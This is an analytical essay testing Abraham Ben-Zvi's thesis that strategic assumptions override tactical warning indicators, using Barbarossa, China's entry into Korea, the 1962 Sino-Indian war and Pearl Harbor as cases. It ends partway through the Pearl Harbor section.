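# Strategic assumptions and tactical indicators in surprise attack: Ben-Zvi's thesis, its test cases and AI forecasting

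## What Ben-Zvi argued and how it can be tested

A surprise attack catches the other side unready, usually at the start of a war. The best-known cases are Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 (Operation Barbarossa), Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor that December, and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. Such attempts nearly always succeed. The military historian Azar Gat, writing for the Israeli research institute INSS (2024), listed about a dozen twentieth-century attempts to open a war by surprise and found that none failed.

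The puzzle is why the attacked states were unprepared when they usually held information that pointed to the attack. The United States was not ready in 1941, even though its code-breakers could read secret Japanese messages and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. Israel was also caught unready in 1973, although its intelligence had "ample and accurate information on enemy moves and dispositions", as Avi Shlaim wrote in *World Politics* (1976).

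In *Hindsight and Foresight* (1976), an article in the same issue of that journal, the political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi argued that states enter a crisis with a settled belief about when the enemy would attack, and keep it without rechecking it even as signs of an imminent attack accumulate. The thesis is simple, but its appeal may be misleading. After a disaster, somebody can always name a belief that kept people from seeing it coming, so the thesis needs a test that it could fail.

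### Noise, deception, and the claim that nobody was surprised

Two explanations were already in circulation. Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), borrowed the terms "signal" and "noise" from radio. Signals are information that points to the coming attack, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading information that arrives with them. As Robert Zarate recounts in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and her husband Albert, she found that the United States had plenty of relevant pieces of information and "a plethora of irrelevant ones". Intelligence analysts were scattered across the separate armed services. Messages that look like plain warnings today were ambiguous in December 1941, and a good deal of evidence supported each of the wrong readings. On this account, the analysts could not pick out the signals, and they need not have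 been stubborn to miss them. A reader who knows the outcome is in a poor position to blame them.

Barton Whaley, in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), thought this left out the attacker. Some noise is accidental, but the enemy plants some of it, and a good deceiver tries to make the victim certain of something false rather than just confused. This is how Whaley understood the German effort to persuade Stalin that demands would come before any invasion. If Whaley is right, more information may not help at all, because the deceiver will supply some of it.

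Other writers argued that the supposed victim of a surprise attack saw it coming, and had often provoked it, because a war started by the other side would serve its purposes. Ben-Zvi called these writers "analytic-revisionist" and first criticized them in *The study of surprise attacks* (1979). Books of this kind exist on Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of the Korean War, and Zvi Klein wrote a similar article about October 1973. In *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, Ben-Zvi (1995) replied that such accounts greatly overrate the human ability to plan and manipulate events, and that Klein's has no supporting evidence. The reply seems right, but the revisionist accounts are a useful reminder that "the leaders did not expect it" is a factual claim that needs evidence.

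The three explanations imply different states of mind in the people in charge. Wohlstetter describes analysts who are unsure, while Whaley describes analysts who are sure of a story the enemy planted. In Ben-Zvi's account, they are sure of something they worked out for themselves, perhaps years earlier, and no deception is needed. The remedies also differ. Better sorting of information would help against noise, and suspicion of one's sources would help against deception, but neither does much for a government that has stopped examining its own beliefs.

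### The 1976 framework

Ben-Zvi sorted the threatened state's beliefs into two categories. "Strategic assumptions of possibilities" are its beliefs, explicit or implicit, about "the conditions and circumstances" under which the adversary would strike. "Tactical assumptions of actualities" are assumptions that the observer believes have already come true or are about to. These labels can be shortened to "strategic assumption" and "tactical assumption" without losing meaning.

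A case from the Norwegian scholar Johan Jørgen Holst, which Ben-Zvi mentions only in a footnote, illustrates a strategic assumption. In April 1940 Norway's foreign minister, Halvdan Koht, did not doubt that Germany could attack his country, but he expected an ultimatum first. He had concluded from the crises over Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland that Hitler made demands before sending troops. Germany had warned him against giving way to Allied pressure over the ore traffic, but he did not take those warnings for an ultimatum, so he did not expect an attack. His belief was reasonable, rested on evidence and gave him a condition to watch for, but the Germans invaded while he was still watching for it.

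Ben-Zvi's later work, including the 1995 article throughout, uses the phrase "tactical indicators" for observable signs such as missile batteries moved up to a border or bridging equipment brought to a canal. A tactical assumption is an observer's interpretation of such a sign. If an observer sees pontoon bridges beside a canal, "they are about to cross" and "they are practicing a crossing" are both tactical assumptions.

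This distinction affects which cases the thesis covers. Ben-Zvi's finding concerns discrepancies between strategic and tactical assumptions. Strictly, it covers only an observer who concludes that the enemy is about to cross and then lets the strategic assumption overrule that conclusion. An observer who concludes that the activity is an exercise sees no discrepancy. But very often the observer reaches that conclusion because of the strategic assumption, which has then had its effect earlier and less visibly. Both patterns should count for the thesis if there is evidence that the strategic assumption led the observer to dismiss the threat. That evidence is needed because an exercise is sometimes the better explanation given what is known at the time.

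The article covers five failures: Barbarossa, Pearl Harbor, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, the Sino-Indian border war of October 1962 and the war of October 1973. In each, Ben-Zvi found, the strategic assumption prevailed over the tactical one "without reassessment of the situation". Those last words carry most of the weight. A belief can beat the contrary evidence after an honest review, and the people who held it may then have been unlucky or may have judged badly. Ben-Zvi's claim is that the belief won by default. (All five cases are failures, so they cannot show how often holding on to an assumption turns out well.)

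### Intentions and capabilities

Most strategic assumptions contain two kinds of judgement. An intention assessment is a judgement of whether and when the adversary means to attack, and a capability assessment is a judgement of what the adversary could achieve if it did.

In 1995 Ben-Zvi divided intentions again, into basic and immediate ones. Basic intentions are an adversary's general aims, ideology and habitual way of calculating, and immediate intentions are what it is about to do. A government can understand an adversary's basic intentions but misjudge its immediate ones. For example, it may know that its neighbor wants lost territory back but wrongly feel sure that the neighbor won't attack this year.

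Ben-Zvi pointed out that much of an army's capability can't be photographed, including its morale, the quality of its command and communications, its doctrine, and whether it can absorb a new and complicated weapon and use it well. Capabilities have a reputation as the easier half to assess because anyone with good photographs can count tanks. Beliefs about the less visible qualities change slowly and blend into beliefs about what sort of people the enemy are.

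People often confuse the two judgements by inferring intention from capability. They reason that an adversary who cannot win will not try. This inference holds only if the adversary assesses its chances the same way and wants nothing that a losing or limited war could give it. In a note to the 1976 article, Ben-Zvi found versions of this error in three of the five cases, one of which was Korea. In the other two, American policymakers in 1941 thought mainly about Japan's military strength relative to their own and overlooked its readiness to take extreme risks at crucial moments, and Israeli policymakers in 1973 underestimated how much frustration can encourage risk-taking. Ben-Zvi later decided that the main Israeli error was in judging capability.

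### China enters the Korean War, 1950

In September 1950, United Nations forces under the American general Douglas MacArthur landed at Inchon and broke the North Korean army that had invaded the South in June. The US government then decided to pursue that army across the 38th parallel, the prewar border, and occupy the North.

That decision rested on the assumption that China would stay out. In a memorandum of October 12, the CIA called full-scale Chinese intervention a continuing possibility but judged it improbable in 1950, barring a Soviet decision for global war, and said the best military moment for it had passed. Three days later, on Wake Island, MacArthur told President Truman that there was very little chance of it. He said that if the Chinese tried to come down as far as Pyongyang, they would be slaughtered, because they had no air force to cover them. The estimate of China's intentions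 therefore depended on an estimate of its capabilities. Ben-Zvi, following Alexander George and Richard Smoke's *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), argued that Washington's mistake was to ignore a difference in motivation. China's leaders cared more about keeping American troops out of North Korea than American leaders cared about occupying it against Chinese opposition.

The indicators were easy to see. On October 3 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador in Peking that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the parallel. Truman discounted the message, partly because he thought the ambassador too friendly to the Chinese. Large Chinese forces had gathered in Manchuria, across the Yalu River from Korea. On October 25 South Korean troops took Chinese prisoners well inside Korea, and at the start of November Chinese units inflicted heavy losses on an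 American cavalry regiment at Unsan. The Chinese then broke contact and disappeared into the hills.

On November 24 MacArthur opened an offensive toward the Yalu that he hoped would end the war. His headquarters estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops were in Korea. The actual number was about 300,000, and they attacked the next night and drove his army out of North Korea.

The scheme fits, though less neatly than the phrase "without reassessment" suggests. After Unsan, nobody could still believe that China would stay out. The new assumption was that China had intervened only with limited forces and for limited ends, such as protecting the border and the power stations along it. On November 8 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur that his mission might need re-examination. He objected strongly, and the next day the National Security Council left his orders unchanged. This was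 a reassessment of a kind, but it was brief and did not reach the central question of whether China would fight a large war to keep the Americans away from the Yalu.

### The Sino-Indian war, 1962

India and China disputed two stretches of the Himalayas, one in the west around Ladakh and one in the east along the McMahon Line, the border that British India had drawn. In November 1961 Jawaharlal Nehru's government adopted what became known as the forward policy, under which the army set up small posts in the disputed territory, some behind Chinese posts.

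The policy made sense only on the assumption that the Chinese would not use force against those posts. The Intelligence Bureau, the civilian service under B. N. Mullik, had provided grounds for this in September 1961, when it reported that the Chinese tended to move into empty territory but kept away from places with even a dozen Indian soldiers. This strategic assumption is as clear as Koht's because it links a condition, Indian presence, to an expected result, Chinese restraint.

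The first important indicator seemed to support it. In July 1962 Chinese troops surrounded a new Indian post in the Galwan valley, in the west, and came very close to it. Delhi told the garrison to hold on. The Chinese did not fire, and Indian officials took this as confirmation. It was weak confirmation, because an army that was not yet ready to shoot would have held its fire just as one that never meant to shoot would. In September Chinese troops came down from the Thag La ridge, in the east, toward another Indian post, and Delhi ordered the army to drive them back. On October 10 a battalion-sized Chinese force attacked an Indian patrol there while the Indian corps commander, B. M. Kaul, was watching. According to Brigadier John Dalvi, whose brigade held the river below, Kaul exclaimed that the Chinese meant business.

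Kaul flew to Delhi to report. The government put off the attack on the ridge but left Dalvi's brigade where it was, strung out along a river under Chinese guns, short of winter clothing and ammunition. On October 20 the Chinese attacked in both sectors at once and destroyed the brigade as a fighting force within the day.

In remarks reprinted by CLAWS, an Indian center for the study of land warfare, Mao Zedong explained the decision by saying that Nehru had stuck his head out and insisted on a fight, and that it would be unfriendly to refuse him. India's assumption was also the basis of a policy, and that policy helped bring on the attack. Mao's remark points to this, even allowing for his sense of humor, and an analysis that only sets assumptions against indicators can miss it. The same thing happened in Korea, where Washington judged that China would stay out, acted on that judgment by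 marching north, and so created the circumstances in which China came in. An assumption of this sort is hard to give up because the people who drop it have to drop the policy too.

Neither case is worked out as fully as the other three. When Ben-Zvi returned to the subject in 1995, he named both among the episodes that scholars should still "reconstruct scrupulously".

### Four conditions

The thesis explains a case only if four things are true of it:

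1. The people who decided on the response held the strategic assumption.
2. The contrary indicators reached them.
3. They did not reassess the assumption.
4. A reassessment would have changed the response.

Retrospective accounts skip the first condition most often. Ben-Zvi allows for implicit assumptions, which nobody wrote down, and this makes it easy to argue in a circle that leaders who did nothing must have believed nothing would happen. The belief needs separate evidence, such as a memorandum or minutes of a meeting. It must also have been held by the people whose inaction it is meant to explain, since an intelligence chief may hold an assumption that the prime minister does not share, or the reverse. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), an article on the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, argues that leaders' political priorities explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore a warning,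 and that those priorities can override the intelligence estimate. When they do, the analysts' fixed idea explains little. Korea and India both meet the condition, because the CIA memorandum, MacArthur's words on Wake Island and the forward policy itself are all on record.

The second condition separates Ben-Zvi's thesis from Wohlstetter's. If the decisive message sat untranslated in an office or looked the same as hundreds of others, the leaders did not overrule it, because they never received it or could not recognize it. In the autumn of 1950, Zhou's warning reached the president within days, and a commander could hardly have missed the fighting at Unsan. But the leaders did not learn how many Chinese troops were in Korea, because the troops marched at night and hid by day. Concealment therefore explains part of the disaster, and a more open mind in Washington would not have been enough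 to prevent it.

Reassessment is harder to define. If a single meeting counts, hardly any government ever fails to reassess, and the thesis is false in almost every case. If only a change of mind counts, the thesis is true by definition, because every government that was wrong failed to reassess. A workable standard between these would require someone with authority to ask whether the assumption still holds, consider the contrary indicators, and be open to either answer. By that standard, the discussions of November 8 and 9, 1950 are a borderline case. The Indian meeting after October 10 looks more like a failure, because it dealt with whether to attack the ridge, and the participants seem to have assumed that the Chinese would leave a stationary brigade alone. Where leaders did ask the question properly but got the answer wrong, the fault was bad judgement, which is a different diagnosis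 from Ben-Zvi's and calls for a different remedy.

The fourth condition is a counterfactual, so no document can settle it. It is needed because recognizing a threat and responding to it are separate steps. A paper from INSS (2025), written in reply to Gat, uses a definition of surprise as a failure to predict, a failure to prepare, or both. Ben-Zvi likewise came to stress in 1995 that leaders may see an attack coming and still do too little, because they think emergency measures are unnecessary or because something else prevents them from acting. If the army would have been in the same positions whatever its leaders believed about the enemy's plans, those beliefs did not leave it exposed.

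In Korea the condition probably holds. MacArthur could have stopped at the narrow waist of the peninsula, north of Pyongyang, and the British government was suggesting something similar in November. For India the answer depends on the date. By mid-October 1962, the Indian government could have changed its mind and pulled one brigade off a bad river line, perhaps saving it, but it was too late to supply the roads, guns and acclimatized troops that the eastern front lacked. If the government had changed its mind in the winter of 1961, before it set up the posts, it might have prevented the war, but the indicators had hardly begun to arrive by then.

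## Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, June 1941

Joseph Stalin alone decided how the Soviet Union would respond to a threat in 1941, so there is little doubt that his assumptions were the ones that mattered. He had made a nonaggression pact with Hitler in August 1939. In a review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*, the CIA historian Steury (2006) cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that Stalin received in 1940 and 1941. The Germans still achieved complete surprise on June 22. According to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter in a US Army history, within hours of sunrise they had taken every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the eastern Carpathians and were capturing Soviet soldiers in their barracks.

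### What Stalin assumed

Stalin expected war with Germany despite the pact, but not in 1941. He assumed that Germany would not open a second front until it had defeated Britain or made peace with it. He also assumed that Hitler would present demands before attacking, which would leave time to bargain or mobilize.

The belief about Britain had good grounds. Germany had lost the First World War after fighting on two fronts. It was also short of supplies, and an invasion would put its deliveries from the Soviet Union at risk. Anderson (2000), reviewing Gabriel Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion*, quotes Hitler saying in 1939 that he would come to terms with the Russians, defeat the West and only then turn on the Soviet Union.

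Stalin also counted on the size of his army to deter Hitler. According to an account of his last day of peace, published on the history site Weapons and Warfare, he had 25,000 tanks and 18,000 fighter planes, three to four times what Germany had. He arranged for Germans to tour his tank and aircraft factories to show Hitler what he was facing. Stalin inferred Hitler's intentions from Soviet capabilities. The inference failed because Hitler never grasped the numbers, and perhaps would not have cared. In 1942 Hitler told the Finnish military leader Mannerheim that he'd had no idea the Soviets had so many tanks, and that he would have invaded anyway.

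The belief that Germany would issue an ultimatum before attacking rested on the same crises that had misled Koht in Norway. Stalin had himself presented demands to Finland in 1939 and negotiated over them before he attacked. But by the spring of 1941 the belief was out of date. Germany had presented its demands to Norway while its troops were landing, and it presented none to Yugoslavia before invading on April 6, 1941, ten days after a coup in Belgrade had in effect broken that country's pact with Germany. Stalin then had eleven weeks to revise his expectations before Germany attacked the Soviet Union. Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, a study of surprise and deception in war since 1914, found that the Yugoslav General Staff had received accurate warnings, including the date, and disbelieved them.

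### The indicators

The first warning came on December 29, 1940, eleven days after Hitler signed the directive for Barbarossa. It was a report of an attack planned for March 1941, but Germany did not attack that month.

In April Winston Churchill also sent Stalin a warning. He reported that the Germans had begun to move three of their five armored divisions in Romania to southern Poland, but had countermanded the order when they learned of the coup in Belgrade. This implied that Germany meant to turn east once the Balkans were secure. According to Weapons and Warfare, Churchill credited a trusted agent to hide that the information came from decrypted German signals. The warning reached Stalin, but he had an obvious reason to discount it. Britain was losing and wanted the Soviet Union in the war, so it would have sent such a message whether or not it was true.

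The count of German divisions near the border was harder to dismiss as a British trick. Soviet military intelligence, under General Filipp Golikov, put it at 70 in early March, up to 107 on May 5 and 120 to 122 by the end of May. Then the figure stopped rising. According to Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?*, Soviet intelligence partly recorded the rail transports that followed but failed to detect the new arrivals at the border. On June 21 Golikov's estimate was still 120 to 122 divisions, with 122 to 126 facing Britain and the rest in reserve. The real number was 154, plus those of Germany's allies. (Golikov admitted in 1965 that he had distorted intelligence because he feared Stalin, as Bar-Joseph (2018) notes in *Response to Geoffrey Roberts, Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*.)

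So the figures that reached Stalin suggested an army split about evenly between east and west, as one would expect of a country still at war with Britain. They could also suggest that the concentration was incomplete, because 120 divisions were fewer than the Soviet General Staff expected Germany to use in an attack. Working from inflated estimates of the German army, the General Staff had concluded that Germany would commit 173, according to Military Review's *Intelligence service. The first three months of 1941*.

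German aircraft made hundreds of reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory. Stalin knew about them and forbade his forces to shoot the planes down. The Russian Presidential Library's archive collection *June (before June 22)* includes a secret-police record of border violations by foreign aircraft from June 10 to 19. The flights didn't have to mean an invasion, since Germany could have been measuring Soviet strength before making its demands. Stalin may even have welcomed some of them, because what the pilots saw was meant to deter Hitler.

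On May 10 Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, flew to Scotland to propose peace. This alarmed Stalin more than most of the military reports did, because he was watching for an Anglo-German settlement. The British encouraged this fear to draw him away from Germany. On June 2 Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief, gave Stalin a detailed and accurate description of the German deployments. According to Anderson's account of Gorodetsky's book, the report concluded that a German attack would probably follow an agreement with Britain. Stalin thus received the tactical indicators and the strategic assumption in the same document.

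Agents abroad kept sending Moscow dates for a German attack. By June 21, at least fourteen specific dates or periods had reached Moscow, and nearly all had passed without one. Richard Sorge, the Soviet spy in Tokyo, was one of the sources who lost credibility. His message of June 20 reported the German ambassador's opinion that war was inevitable, but gave no date. Stalin already thought war inevitable in the long run, so the message gave him little new information.

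The missed dates should have lowered Stalin's confidence in his sources only slightly. Hitler had originally ordered preparations to be complete by May 15 and later postponed the attack, so some of the "false" reports were true when the agents sent them. Postponement is common. Of the 162 military operations for which Whaley could compare the plan with what happened, 44 percent started late. False alarms preceded 17 of the 102 operations in his study that achieved surprise, but only 3 of the 61 that did not.

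The best-placed informants were in Berlin. On June 17 the state security service sent Stalin a report from a source in the German air force staff, who said that preparations were complete and a strike could come at any time. Stalin wrote on the report, in obscene terms, that the source was spreading disinformation. His note seems impossible to read as mere caution.

In the last days before the invasion, the indicators became more specific. The Germans moved tanks and pontoon bridges into the fenced zone along the border and began taking down their own barbed wire. Soviet counterintelligence learned that German saboteurs had orders to report to German units on Soviet soil if the army crossed the border before they returned. On June 20 the head of the port of Riga reported that all 25 German ships there were preparing to leave the next day, loaded or not. On June 21 a Soviet spy in the German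 embassy in Moscow reported that staff living elsewhere had been told to move into the embassy and that everyone expected war that night. Intelligence of this kind reached Stalin within hours. The harmless explanation was now that Hitler was applying final pressure before stating his terms, or that his generals were trying to start a war without him.

### An explanation for what Germany could not hide

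The Germans could not conceal three million men, so they gave false reasons for the troops' presence. In February 1941 their high command began Operations Shark and Harpoon, simulated preparations to invade Britain from France and Norway. Ziemke's *Stalin Deceived* describes these operations as cover for the eastern deployment. The Germans also leaked claims that the troops near the Soviet border were on maneuvers for the invasion of Britain, according to *Codeword Barbarossa*, Stine's (1974) review of Whaley's later book. Murphy reprinted two letters in which Hitler seems to have told Stalin much the same thing, adding that the troops were out of reach of British bombers. The letters' authenticity is open to question.

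The ultimatum story helped the Germans more. Göring told British contacts, whom he knew to be indiscreet, that he had drawn up a list of demands for the Soviets. Goebbels's staff spread a rumor that Hitler would ask for a ninety-nine-year lease on Ukraine. Soviet agents picked up such stories and reported them alongside true ones.

Whaley's theory of deception explains why this worked so well. He argued in *Stratagem* that the best deception produces warning signals that fit two explanations, with the false one more plausible to the victim. A state will mass troops, fly reconnaissance and let threats leak out whether it plans to extort concessions or to invade. Each additional division on the border therefore supported both explanations about equally, and Stalin could not determine which was right by collecting more reports of the same kind. Better sorting of signals from noise would not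 have helped him either, because the genuine signals fit the false explanation.

The explanations did differ on whether Germany would make a demand, since an extortionist has to say what he wants and be available to receive it. On June 18 Goebbels noted in his diary that Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, had asked to visit Berlin and been put off. The state secretary at the German foreign ministry wrote that he worried most that a generous gesture by Stalin would upset the German plans. On June 21 the Soviet embassy tried all day to deliver a note to Ribbentrop, the German foreign minister, who had left Berlin to avoid receiving it. Stalin could not read the diaries, but he knew that nobody in Berlin would talk to his diplomats. This was probably the most telling indicator he had, and he responded by having the embassy keep trying.

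Whaley called the surprise "a direct consequence of German deception operations." Taken literally, this would leave Ben-Zvi's thesis with little to explain, since Stalin would have believed what the Germans told him. The timing suggests that each account explains part of the surprise. Reports of ultimatums began arriving in June, according to Military Review, but the belief that Hitler would finish with Britain first was much older. The Germans did not have to plant that belief, and they built their story on it. Stalin's desire to evade war made the deception more credible, according to the publisher's summary of Barros and Gregor's *Double Deception*.

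On the ultimatum, though, Whaley's argument is stronger. Many British officials also believed that Hitler would make demands, and some still believed it after decrypted messages had revealed German orders for war. They did not share Stalin's temperament or his need to believe it. A more open-minded ruler in Moscow might well have believed the same thing, at least until mid-June.

### What the archives changed

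Whaley and Ben-Zvi wrote before historians could work in the Soviet archives. Gorodetsky used those archives to argue that the intelligence was far less clear than legend suggests. In his account, the best-informed officials often combined accurate reports of German deployments with reassuring predictions about German intentions, and Stalin's assumptions were rational given what he read. Gorodetsky also argued that Stalin eventually recognized the danger and started to prepare, but kept hoping to appease Hitler. Murphy, drawing on three published collections of Soviet documents, thought the intelligence was excellent and blamed Stalin alone for ignoring it.

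The total of 87 warnings is a poor guide to whether Murphy or Gorodetsky is right. Steury broadly agrees with Murphy but thinks he accepted too much as warning. The German troop movements of July 1940, for example, may have had nothing to do with an invasion. *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*, a thesis by Czak (2014), offers a way to reconcile Murphy and Gorodetsky. Czak found that the intelligence was muddled and easy to discount through the spring, but clear by the beginning of June. If so, Gorodetsky's defense of Stalin is fairly strong for April and weak for the last three weeks before the invasion.

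Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott looked for the explanation in Stalin's personality. Replying to the historian Geoffrey Roberts, who defended Stalin's conduct as political calculation, Bar-Joseph asked what sort of person would believe that hundreds of proven spies from Berlin to Tokyo had all become British tools. He blamed paranoia and a strong need for certainty. But paranoia might just as easily have made Stalin suspect Hitler. In *Sudden Attack*, a review of Bar-Joseph's book on the subject, Siman-Tov objects that Stalin scorned intelligence before the invasion and listened to it eagerly afterward, and the same personality can hardly explain both.

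The archives have also intensified a debate over whether Stalin was planning his own attack. The former Soviet officer who writes as Viktor Suvorov claimed that Hitler struck just before a Soviet offensive, which would explain why so much of the Red Army was close to the border. Few historians accept this. The army was badly supplied and still reorganizing after its poor performance against Finland, and Anderson judges that Gorodetsky exposed Suvorov's case as speculation and distortion.

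### Fear of provoking the war

A more serious rival to Ben-Zvi's explanation is that Stalin may have taken the danger seriously but held back because he thought visible preparations would provoke the attack. The political scientist Betts stressed this belief in *Surprise Attack* (1982). Molotov later defended the policy in similar terms, saying that if Stalin had acted on the warnings, "we would have given Hitler an excuse to attack us sooner."

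Some of Stalin's decisions fit this explanation much better than they fit disbelief. When he heard about the German ships at Riga, he ordered the port to let them go, because Hitler could treat their detention as grounds for war. He kept Soviet planes at least six miles from the border. He refused to let the troops take up combat positions, fearing that German generals who wanted war would use the move to force Hitler into it. He also remembered 1914, when Russian mobilization had helped turn a crisis into a war.

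Stalin did allow some precautions, which he would not have done if he had thought an attack impossible. He let the army move forces west in secret. He gave in to Timoshenko, the defense commissar, and Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, who wanted to camouflage airfields and depots, and a government resolution of June 20 addressed this. At about two in the afternoon on June 21, he ordered Moscow's air defenses to 75 percent readiness.

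Fear of provoking Hitler made sense only if he had not yet decided to attack. He had already set the date, so Soviet restraint could not stop him, and Soviet preparations would at worst have brought the attack forward by a few days. Stalin's caution depended on his belief that Hitler was still bargaining. If he thought there was a fair chance of avoiding war until 1942, he might reasonably have accepted some military risk for it, but he needed to reassess that chance in June.

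Bar-Joseph compares Stalin with Timoshenko and Zhukov, who also wanted to delay the war until 1942 but asked for stronger measures from May onward. Stalin refused nearly all of them. If the two men shared his aim and his fear of escalation, they must have differed from him partly in how likely they thought an attack was. The evidence is imperfect, since much of it comes from generals who had good reason to remember themselves as right. Weapons and Warfare describes the two men as less certain. In its account, they could see that Germany was ready to invade but supposed that Stalin knew something they did not, and they knew that contradicting him could be dangerous.

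A first meeting on the evening of June 21 ended at about 8:15 with nothing important decided. Zhukov then telephoned to report that a German deserter had said the invasion was hours away, and Stalin called Zhukov and Timoshenko in. They pressed for general mobilization. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the deserter to provoke a conflict. Timoshenko said he thought the man was telling the truth, and the two commanders produced a draft order to put the border troops on alert.

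The directive sent around midnight warned of a possible surprise attack on June 22 or 23. It ordered troops to occupy their firing positions secretly before dawn and disperse their aircraft, but not to respond to provocations or take any other measures without special orders. These instructions reflected both of Stalin's concerns, since commanders had to prepare for an invasion without provoking one. Many units received the directive after the bombing had started.

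### How far the thesis holds

Barbarossa easily meets the first of the four conditions, because Stalin made the decisions and his remarks and written comments at the time show what he assumed. It also meets the second, because the indicators reached him, although the count of divisions was more than thirty too low, which made the German deployment look less lopsided than it was.

Stalin failed to reassess his assumptions until the evening before the attack. He kept expecting an ultimatum even after Germany attacked Yugoslavia without one. He treated the passing of predicted invasion dates as evidence of deceit. When his ambassador in Berlin, who knew what the Kremlin wanted to hear, finally reported that an invasion was imminent, Stalin concluded that British agents had fooled the ambassador. Nobody around Stalin could safely ask whether his assumptions still held. His discussion with Timoshenko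 and Zhukov that evening came closer to a real review, because he asked what to do and accepted part of their answer. But it took place only a few hours before the attack, and he still thought Hitler might be open to negotiation.

The thesis needs to be narrowed on the fourth condition. Gorodetsky thought it hard, even in hindsight, to find a safe alternative for Stalin, and Czak judged that by June it was probably too late to react without Germany noticing. Being noticed is no longer a reason against reacting once one accepts that Germany was going to attack anyway. But even if Stalin had changed his mind in June, he could not have replaced the officers he had shot or added to the army's roughly 1,800 modern heavy and medium tanks.

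An earlier alert could have got the men out of their barracks, spread out the aircraft and prepared the bridges for demolition. The Soviet navy's experience suggests how much even a short warning could help. Admiral Kuznetsov raised the fleets' readiness on June 19 and again on the night of the attack, and by his account they lost no ships in the first raids. German attacks on the naval bases were much lighter than those on the airfields, so the comparison overstates the effect of his alerts. Still, it is reasonable to blame Stalin's assumptions for the loss, within a day, of much of the Soviet air force on the ground and most of the border defenses. They explain much less of the defeats that followed that summer, which an alert Red Army would probably also have suffered in some form.

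## Pearl Harbor, December 1941, and the contrast with Midway

On Sunday, December 7, 1941, about 350 aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, its base on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, killing more than 2,400 Americans. Unlike in Moscow, where Stalin himself received the warnings and gave the orders based on his own assumptions, dozens of people in Washington and Hawaii shared these roles, and they often held different assumptions and saw different intelligence.

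Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the fleet. Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army forces in Hawaii, whose fighters and anti-aircraft guns were assigned to protect the fleet in harbor. Neither man could give the other orders. Kimmel answered to Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations in Washington, and Short answered to General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff there.

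### What Americans assumed

One assumption was that Japan would not dare to attack a country so much stronger. Ben-Zvi (1980), in *Perception, Action and Reaction*, attributed it to a group that dominated policy toward Japan: Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau and State Department adviser Stanley Hornbeck. They expected economic sanctions to make Japan back down. Stimson told the cabinet in October 1940 that an American embargo in 1919 had brought Japanese troops out of Siberia "like whipped puppies". When a junior diplomat from the Tokyo embassy warned that Japan might attack out of desperation, Hornbeck challenged him to name one country that had ever gone to war for that reason. On November 27, 1941, Hornbeck put the odds at five to one against war with Japan by December 15.

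Like MacArthur in Korea, these men inferred intention from capability. But the oil embargo of 1941 forced Japan's leaders to choose between giving up their conquests and seizing oil elsewhere before their stocks ran out. It also pushed the army's middle-ranking officers toward war. As in India in 1962, the policy based on the assumption helped make it false.

A second assumption was that Japan would strike south, toward British Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, for oil, rubber and tin. This was correct, and Japanese troops began landing in Malaya shortly before the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor. The mistake was to think that a campaign in the south ruled out an attack elsewhere.

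Short worried instead about sabotage. More than a third of Hawaii's people were of Japanese descent, and he thought some of them might act against his bases, though no sabotage took place. He chose the lowest of his three levels of alert and had his aircraft parked close together so that fewer guards could watch them, which made the aircraft easy to bomb.

### Washington expected war

American code-breakers had been reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher since 1940. In November 1941 they read messages in which Tokyo gave its negotiators in Washington a deadline of November 29, after which things would happen automatically. According to Stimson's diary, President Roosevelt warned his advisers on November 25 that Japan might attack as early as the following Monday.

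On November 27 Stark opened a dispatch to Kimmel and the Asiatic Fleet by calling it a war warning. He told them to expect an aggressive move within days and named the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets. Since the Philippines were American territory, Stark was no longer assuming, if he ever had, that Japan would spare the United States. After the war, a congressional committee wrote of "the almost certain knowledge that war was at hand", as quoted in WTOP's *The Lessons Never Learned From the Pearl Harbor Attacks* (2016).

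This is awkward for Ben-Zvi's account. He wrote that several policymakers believed almost to the end that Japan would attack a British, Dutch or French possession rather than challenge the United States directly. That describes Hornbeck well but Stimson badly, at least after November 25. A belief about where Japan would attack left Hawaii exposed, and the people who held it mostly agreed that Japan was hostile and about to move.

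### Hawaii was a familiar target

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an air attack on Pearl Harbor had been a standard scenario in the Navy's annual fleet exercises since 1928. In a 1932 exercise, Admiral Harry Yarnell brought two carriers close to Oahu undetected and launched their planes at dawn on a Sunday. In June 1940 Marshall ordered the Army in Hawaii to prepare for a possible raid from across the Pacific, and it stayed on alert for weeks, but no raid came.

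In January 1941 Secretary of the Navy Frank Knox signed a letter, quoted by E-International Relations, calling it "easily possible" that war would begin with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. That March the air commanders in Hawaii, Frederick Martin of the Army and Patrick Bellinger of the Navy, concluded that the most likely and most dangerous attack on Oahu would come from carriers within 300 miles, probably at dawn, and could well achieve complete surprise. An Army study in August considered an attack by as many as six carriers, the number Japan used, and called for 180 heavy bombers to search the surrounding ocean, when Hawaii had a dozen.

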